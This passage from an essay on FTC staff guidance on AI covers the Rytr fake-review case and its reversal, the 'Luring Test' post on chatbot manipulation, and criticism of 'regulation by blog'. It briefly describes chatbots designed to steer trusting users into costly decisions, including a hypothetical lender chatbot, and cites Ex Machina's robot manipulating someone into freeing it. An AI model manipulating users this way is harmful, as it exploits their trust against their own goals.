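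Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on unfairness. She objected that the FTC had speculated about harm and ignored the benefits. She argued that even a wrong detail could be useful, because a draft that mentions shedding might remind a dog owner that the shampoo had made it worse. She also criticised the Commission for using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject. Her concern was that other companies follow settlements closely and may change their behaviour out of fear. In a footnote, though, she accepted that the drafts from some of the heaviest users "seem likely to have been fake if used".

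### The White House instruction and the reversal

The dissenters' view became the agency's after the change of administration. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration for "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in full in IAPP's *A view from DC*). The FTC was also to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and where appropriate seek to change or set aside any that had the same effect. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, noted that the plan "is not a formally binding document", but the FTC later wrote that the plan "requires" the review.

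Atleson, by then in private practice, reasoned in August 2025 that straightforward deceptive marketing cases were presumably outside the plan's scope. He did not discuss Rytr, which was not a straightforward deceptive marketing case.

On 22 December 2025 the Commission set aside the Rytr order in a 2-0 vote. Ferguson, now the chairman, and Mark Meador were the only commissioners left. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the first FTC action to carry out the plan. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency appears to have set aside a final order on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades.

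The two commissioners gave mainly legal reasons. They found that the facts in the complaint matched none of the three situations in the table, and wrote that it is "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive when it has a legitimate use for consumers. Rytr's usage records were the closest thing to evidence that it knew users were breaking the law, but the FTC had never alleged that it knew or should have known. The unfairness count failed because the agency had not shown likely injury or weighed the benefits. The commissioners concluded that the order corrected no violation, and so burdened innovation without protecting anyone. Christopher Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, objected in the FTC announcement to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

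No court has ruled on either position. Rytr agreed to the ban in 2024 and to its removal a year later, so nobody contested either decision before a judge. A future Commission could return to the broader theory, and *No More Rytr's Block* (Advertising Law Updates, 2025) predicted that the reversal would add to long-term uncertainty.

### Foresight, knowledge and the pencil

The complaint, the dissents and the set-aside order do not cite Atleson's post. The post and the case both rest on the idea that a toolmaker should answer for misuse it could foresee, and Atleson had listed fake consumer reviews among the likely misuses. The Federal Register notice also gives his division as the contact for the case. Neither connection shows that the post led to the complaint, and the reversal did not formally withdraw the post.

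A good argument for Atleson's side is that a toolmaker can often prevent fraud more easily than anyone else. Rytr could have capped the number of reviews, refused requests about "replica" goods or asked users to supply the details themselves. By the time of the complaint, it had dropped the feature and was still selling the others. The pencil comparison is also weak here, because a pencil does not make up a review from a satisfied dog owner. In Advertising Law Updates' *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials*, a Frankfurt Kurnit lawyer compared a writing assistant to "a good editor", but a good editor would not make up the customer's experience.

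It is hard to say where liability for foreseeable misuse should stop. Anyone who sells a general chatbot can foresee that some customers will ask it for fake reviews. If that were enough for liability, the FTC could act against nearly every such product, including those whose users are mostly honest. Removing Rytr's review button would also have achieved little if its subscribers could get the same text from another chatbot. A knowledge requirement sets a better limit because it covers only suppliers who have seen the fraud, or plain signs of it, and carry on.

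The 2024 complaint might have passed that test with more evidence. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. If the FTC had shown that someone at Rytr saw those figures, and had traced some of the reviews to shopping sites, it would have had a much more conventional case.

The charge of overreach is therefore partly right about the post too. Atleson wrote that Section 5 "can apply" to toolmakers, which was true and still is. But he did not indicate that whether it applies may depend on what the maker knows, so a company could easily conclude that foreseeable misuse was enough to make it liable.

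### What survives

His fourth question is unaffected, because an advertiser that misleads buyers with a deepfake is responsible for its own deception. The FTC can also still act against tools with no legitimate use, and against suppliers who know or have reason to know that a customer is breaking the law. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) said the agency was taking action against firms that help dishonest merchants collect payments from consumers.

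The FTC used the doctrine again in May 2026. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) describes the count as apparently the first of its kind since the reversal. CMG Media and two smaller firms had marketed an AI tool called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up conversations through smart devices and used them to target ads. According to the FTC, the tool did not exist and the companies were reselling email lists. The agency charged the smaller firms with giving CMG the misleading sales material, conduct that belongs in the first row of the table. The three companies agreed to pay $930,000 in total. The case does not revive Atleson's broader claim, because the fault lay in the sales material, not in what customers did with a working tool.

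Atleson's advice on whether to launch a product and on building in safeguards is now mostly a matter of prudence. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta (2026) tells Holland & Knight's clients that the FTC wants a "concrete connection" between a company's conduct and a violation before it restricts an AI product. The present Commission is unlikely to sue the maker of a tool with honest uses just because it skipped these steps. But a company that discovers misuse and ignores it is closer to the clockmaker's position.

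The FTC's reversal on Rytr did not help people who post fake reviews. Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* explains that the agency's rule against fake reviews, which took effect in October 2024, covers those generated by AI. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* reports that the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies under that rule about half an hour after it announced that it was setting the Rytr order aside.

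## The May post on chatbots and the argument over staff guidance

In *The Luring Test*, published on 1 May 2023, Atleson turned to chatbots. Their makers may not exaggerate what their AI can do or help anyone cheat. People trust a chatbot because it sounds confident and friendly, and the company behind it can use that trust to sell them things. The title puns on the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

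### Unearned trust

Atleson gave two reasons why people trust chatbots too much. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine because it seems neutral. The other is anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as if it were human. Designers can encourage this by having a chatbot call itself "I" and use emojis. Users may then feel that it understands them and is on their side, even though many chatbots give confident but fictional answers.

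He worried most that companies would use this "unearned human trust" to steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or work. He compared the danger to design tricks that the FTC had already challenged in cases about financial offers, in-game purchases and attempts to cancel services. He also expected companies to place advertising inside chatbots' answers, and wrote that people should know when a commercial relationship influences where an answer steers them. They should "certainly" know, he wrote, whether they are talking to a person or a machine.

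Atleson ended the post with a hint to companies that were cutting staff. He wrote that it was "perhaps not the best time" to dismiss people who worked on AI ethics, because the cuts "might not be a good look" if the FTC asked how a company had assessed its risks. Section 5 does not require companies to employ an ethics team, so the remark is useful only as a sign of what might make an investigator doubt a company's account of that assessment.

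### Six takeaways and a prize

WilmerHale's *FTC Warns Companies about Generative AI*, which Nahra, Evers and colleagues (2023) also published on a New York University blog about corporate compliance, called the post significant "FTC guidance" and reduced it to six takeaways. Four are about disclosure, such as making clear that an ad is an ad, and the other two are to train employees with later uses of the tools in mind and to monitor what the tools do. The lawyers explained automation bias, pronouns and emojis earlier in the alert but left them out of the takeaways, even though they were what was new in the post. The omission is understandable, since a client can quickly label its ads but would not know how to follow an instruction to be less trusted.

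WilmerHale also stated one point more strongly than Atleson had. He described a concern that companies might steer people into harmful decisions. WilmerHale wrote in its alert that the FTC "is aware of generative AI steering people" into them, which sounds as though the agency had already found cases.

The next day, The Fashion Law's *FTC Releases New Guidance Amid Companies' Adoption of Generative AI* (2023) said companies were "essentially being put on notice" that manipulation by chatbots can be illegal even if it does not harm every customer. It left out Atleson's condition that manipulation can be unlawful "when it causes people to take actions contrary to their intended goals". Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about 'unfair' AI practices* named Atleson as the post's author but attributed its reminder to "the commission". It also gave ad personalisation as an example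 of tricking people, though Atleson had only told companies considering it that the FTC often brings cases over deceptive design. It noted, as context for the line about ethics staff, that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team in March.

This post won a place in Aspen Digital's Hall of Fame, a prize for describing AI clearly. According to Aspen Digital (2023), the judges chose 15 winners from hundreds of excerpts from more than 80 publications. Atleson's was the only winner from a government agency, as the FTC noted. The winning excerpt, his opening paragraph, contains no legal advice. It recalls a robot in the film *Ex Machina* that manipulates someone into freeing it. The judges liked that he wrote about companies designing tools to persuade people rather than about machines acting on their own.

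According to the award page, Atleson said that the posts send clear messages from the FTC to industry, a claim that also appeared on the agency's blog. Reporters and lawyers who treated his view as the agency's were therefore following his own description.

### Two chatbots and the charge of vagueness

*Deciphering the Recent FTC Trilogy*, a law-firm article on JD Supra, describes the first three posts as making progressively broader claims. It calls the February post "FTC 101". By May, it says, the agency was going "as broadly as possible" and raising issues at the "cutting edge of consumer protection", mostly by suggesting that practices might be unfair. Some parts of the May post are too vague for a company to follow, but others are clear enough.

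Suppose someone asks a travel company's chatbot which hotel near the station is best for a family. The chatbot recommends the Grand without mentioning that the hotel pays the company a commission. This is an ordinary deception case. The FTC would ask whether the omission is likely to mislead a reasonable traveller and whether it matters to the booking. It would not have to prove that the Grand was dirty or overpriced. Someone who asks for the best hotel expects an answer based on merit, and would probably look further if they knew about the commission.

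The agency had already given guidance on undisclosed ads in search results and on native advertising, which imitates the content around it. Atleson applied the same principle to chatbots, asking companies to separate paid answers from unpaid ones and label them. The agency's current leaders would probably agree, since Mufarrige applied the same test to hidden prices in March 2026.

Suppose an online lender offers a budgeting chatbot. It has a first name, uses emojis, remembers a customer's dog and asks about her day. After two months it suggests one of the lender's loans. It gives the correct interest rate and reminds her that it is the lender's software. She takes the loan, although she had signed up to save money.

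The chatbot has told her nothing false. The FTC could try to argue that its manner implied a concern for her interests that the lender did not have, but unfairness is the more natural theory, and it requires much more proof:

- **Substantial injury.** The agency would need evidence that the friendly design led customers into costly loans. Some of them would have borrowed anyway, so it would help to compare them with people who used a plainer version.
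- **Harm they could not reasonably avoid.** The customer could have compared lenders in a few minutes. Automation bias and anthropomorphism help the FTC here, because they may explain why she did not.
- **Benefits that do not outweigh the injury.** The same friendly manner may help other customers stick to their budgets.

Atleson's phrase about "intended goals" offers a partial test, and this customer seems to meet it, since she meant to save and ended up borrowing. But a shopper who goes out for milk and buys a cake has also departed from a goal, and nobody would consider that grounds for a lawsuit. Atleson did not explain how to distinguish manipulation from ordinary salesmanship, or how friendly a chatbot may be. A product designer who read the post would know to label the hotel recommendation but not whether to remove the emojis from the budgeting chatbot.

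The think tank TechFreedom raised a related objection that month, though its speakers did not mention Atleson's posts. Szóka, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Comments of TechFreedom at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*, reminded the commissioners that they must weigh a practice's benefits before calling it unfair, and cited medical research and help for less skilled workers as benefits of AI. Jung wrongly suggested that the FTC must also prove likely injury when it challenges deceptive claims. The provision he quoted, section 5(n) of the FTC Act, covers only unfairness, which is why the hotel case would be much easier to bring than the loan case.

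The FTC was still gathering evidence about friendly chatbots more than two years after the post. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. Mufarrige said the aim was to understand how the companies evaluate and monitor possible harm to young users. An agency would need this sort of information before bringing an unfairness case. Atleson rightly identified the problem early, but in May 2023 no one could have told companies exactly what the law prohibited.

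### How much weight a post deserves

JD Supra's trilogy article explained why the posts came out so far ahead of the cases. An investigation takes "many, many months", whereas "blogs can get out the door far more quickly". Its author also asked an AI tool when the FTC would bring its first case about generative AI, and got a "bit wishy-washy but accurate" answer that nobody could predict it.

Staff can publish a post quickly because it doesn't go through most of the steps that give other documents their authority. No commissioner votes on it, no opposing lawyer tests its reasoning, and the staff need not answer public comments before publishing. Readers could comment on the blog afterwards, but their comments were no substitute for those steps. The comments under the May post on the FTC's site included a string of Russian advertisements for LED lamps, a complaint about influencers' undisclosed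 financial ties, and a call for heavy regulation of image generators.

Readers also had little help in telling whose views the post expressed. The same page carried a notice that readers' comments did not represent the FTC's views, but no such notice about the post. Atleson wrote of "a key FTC concern" and of companies that want "to convince us", and referred to "FTC staff" only near the end. By contrast, the text of Mufarrige's 2026 speech begins with a note that the views are his own, even though he runs the consumer protection bureau.

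Some lawyers call the practice "regulation by blog". The phrase comes from a JD Supra article about an FTC post on health data, not from a critique of Atleson. Its author accepted the post's summary of earlier cases but objected that it went on to condemn conduct that had not been directly at issue in them. For example, the post suggested that companies that use health data for advertising should say so "front-and-center on the home page". A company that sued over such advice would probably struggle to find a binding decision to challenge, and one that ignored it would not know how much risk it was taking. The complaint would be fair against Atleson's remarks on friendly chatbots, but weak against his advice on hidden advertising, which was supported by years of FTC work.

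A 2022 Kelley Drye article on JD Supra gives the best account of both sides, though it predates Atleson's AI posts and discusses a blog post about companies' duty to disclose data breaches. Its author, who had worked at the FTC, warned that official statements are not law enforcement and lack even the "soft" precedent of a consent order. The author added that such statements let the agency set out principles without tying them to the facts of a case, and that some of the theories might not survive a court challenge or a change of leadership. The later reversal of the Rytr order bore out the warning about leadership, though it concerned a settlement rather than a post.

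The same author thought companies should pay attention anyway, and that it made little difference whether a statement came from the commissioners or their staff. The author argued that statements attract press coverage, can change companies' behaviour faster than a single consent order, and help lawyers predict which theories and remedies the agency will pursue. The article includes no data on changed behaviour, but the claim is plausible. A company that reads a warning while it is still designing a chatbot can easily add a label. If the FTC stayed silent until it had a case, the company might first learn of the problem from a complaint against it.

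Mintz's lawyers came to a similar view. In July 2023 the firm presented a set of FTC documents, settlements and appointments as "insight into the thought process" of the agency (Mintz 2023). In January 2025, when FTC staff published another post on AI risks, Mintz's *FTC Blog Outlines Factors for Companies to Consider About AI* was more explicit about the limits, telling clients that the post was neither binding nor formal guidance but "likely articulates the FTC's thinking and enforcement approach". Few firms had written about Atleson's posts this carefully in 2023.

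The two sides disagree less than it seems, because hardly anyone on either side thinks a post is law. It is harder to settle whether early notice is worth having when nobody outside the agency has had a chance to contest it. Notice about hidden advertising clearly is, since the company must obey the underlying law anyway. Notice about a chatbot's manner is still useful, but a company that redesigned its product because of one paragraph might give up something its customers like to avoid a case that the FTC could not win.

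A commission vote would have given the May post more authority without making it binding, as a dispute in 2026 illustrates. On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which companies that secretly steer an AI system's answers towards ideological aims may violate Section 5. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 (PPC Land, 2026) and invited public comments. If they adopt it, the agency will still have to prove deception case by case, although Arnold & Porter expects the statement to create enforcement risk for developers and their business customers (*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the agency cannot displace state laws that Congress has left alone, and that such a vague statement invites officials to put informal pressure on companies.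 TechFreedom, which had asked for a comment period before the proposal appeared, argued that comments can lead judges to give a policy statement more weight because they are evidence of careful reasoning. Atleson's posts had neither a vote nor a comment period, so a court would have even less reason to defer to them.

### The removals of March 2025

In March 2025 the FTC removed more than 300 posts from the Business Blog, leaving none dated between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025. WIRED first reported the removal, and Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* summarised its reporting. The missing posts include Atleson's whole series, with *The Luring Test*, as well as the 2021 post on biased algorithms and the 2024 post in which Ensor recommended the series to companies.

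Current and former FTC officials spoke to WIRED anonymously because they feared retaliation. One said that telling industry what the agency expects is "in some ways the most important part of enforcement action", and accused the new leadership of trying to erase those messages from history. Another thought that technology companies' profits are really affected by rules on which data they may collect and whether they may train AI on it, and wondered whether the administration meant to relax those rules. These officials were unhappy with the decision, and their opinions do not establish why the leadership made it. The removal is poor evidence of the new leadership's views on AI, because it covered a period rather than a subject. The commissioners did publish their reasons for rejecting the theory behind the Rytr case.

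Deleting the posts did not change what companies may do, because only Congress can amend Section 5. The travel company with the hidden commission would have been breaking the law before Atleson wrote about chatbots and still would be now, so it could not defend itself by pointing to the deletion. The FTC brought the Workado case the month after the removals, and Mufarrige was still citing the 1983 statement on deception a year later.

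Companies lost a free, plain-English explanation, which matters most to those that cannot afford a law firm. The text of the May post survives on the New York University blog that carried WilmerHale's alert, which had also republished Atleson's post in full. A list of links from ML Strategies, a consultancy connected with Mintz, gives a second FTC address for the post, under the agency's consumer alerts rather than its Business Blog.

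Without the originals, readers depend more on the law firms' versions, including where the firms changed Atleson's meaning. Firms also kept using the posts. In June 2025, three months after the removals, Holland & Knight (2025) listed FTC blog posts under "Key Guidance and Public Statements" and included "simulated interactions that appear human" among the agency's particular concerns.
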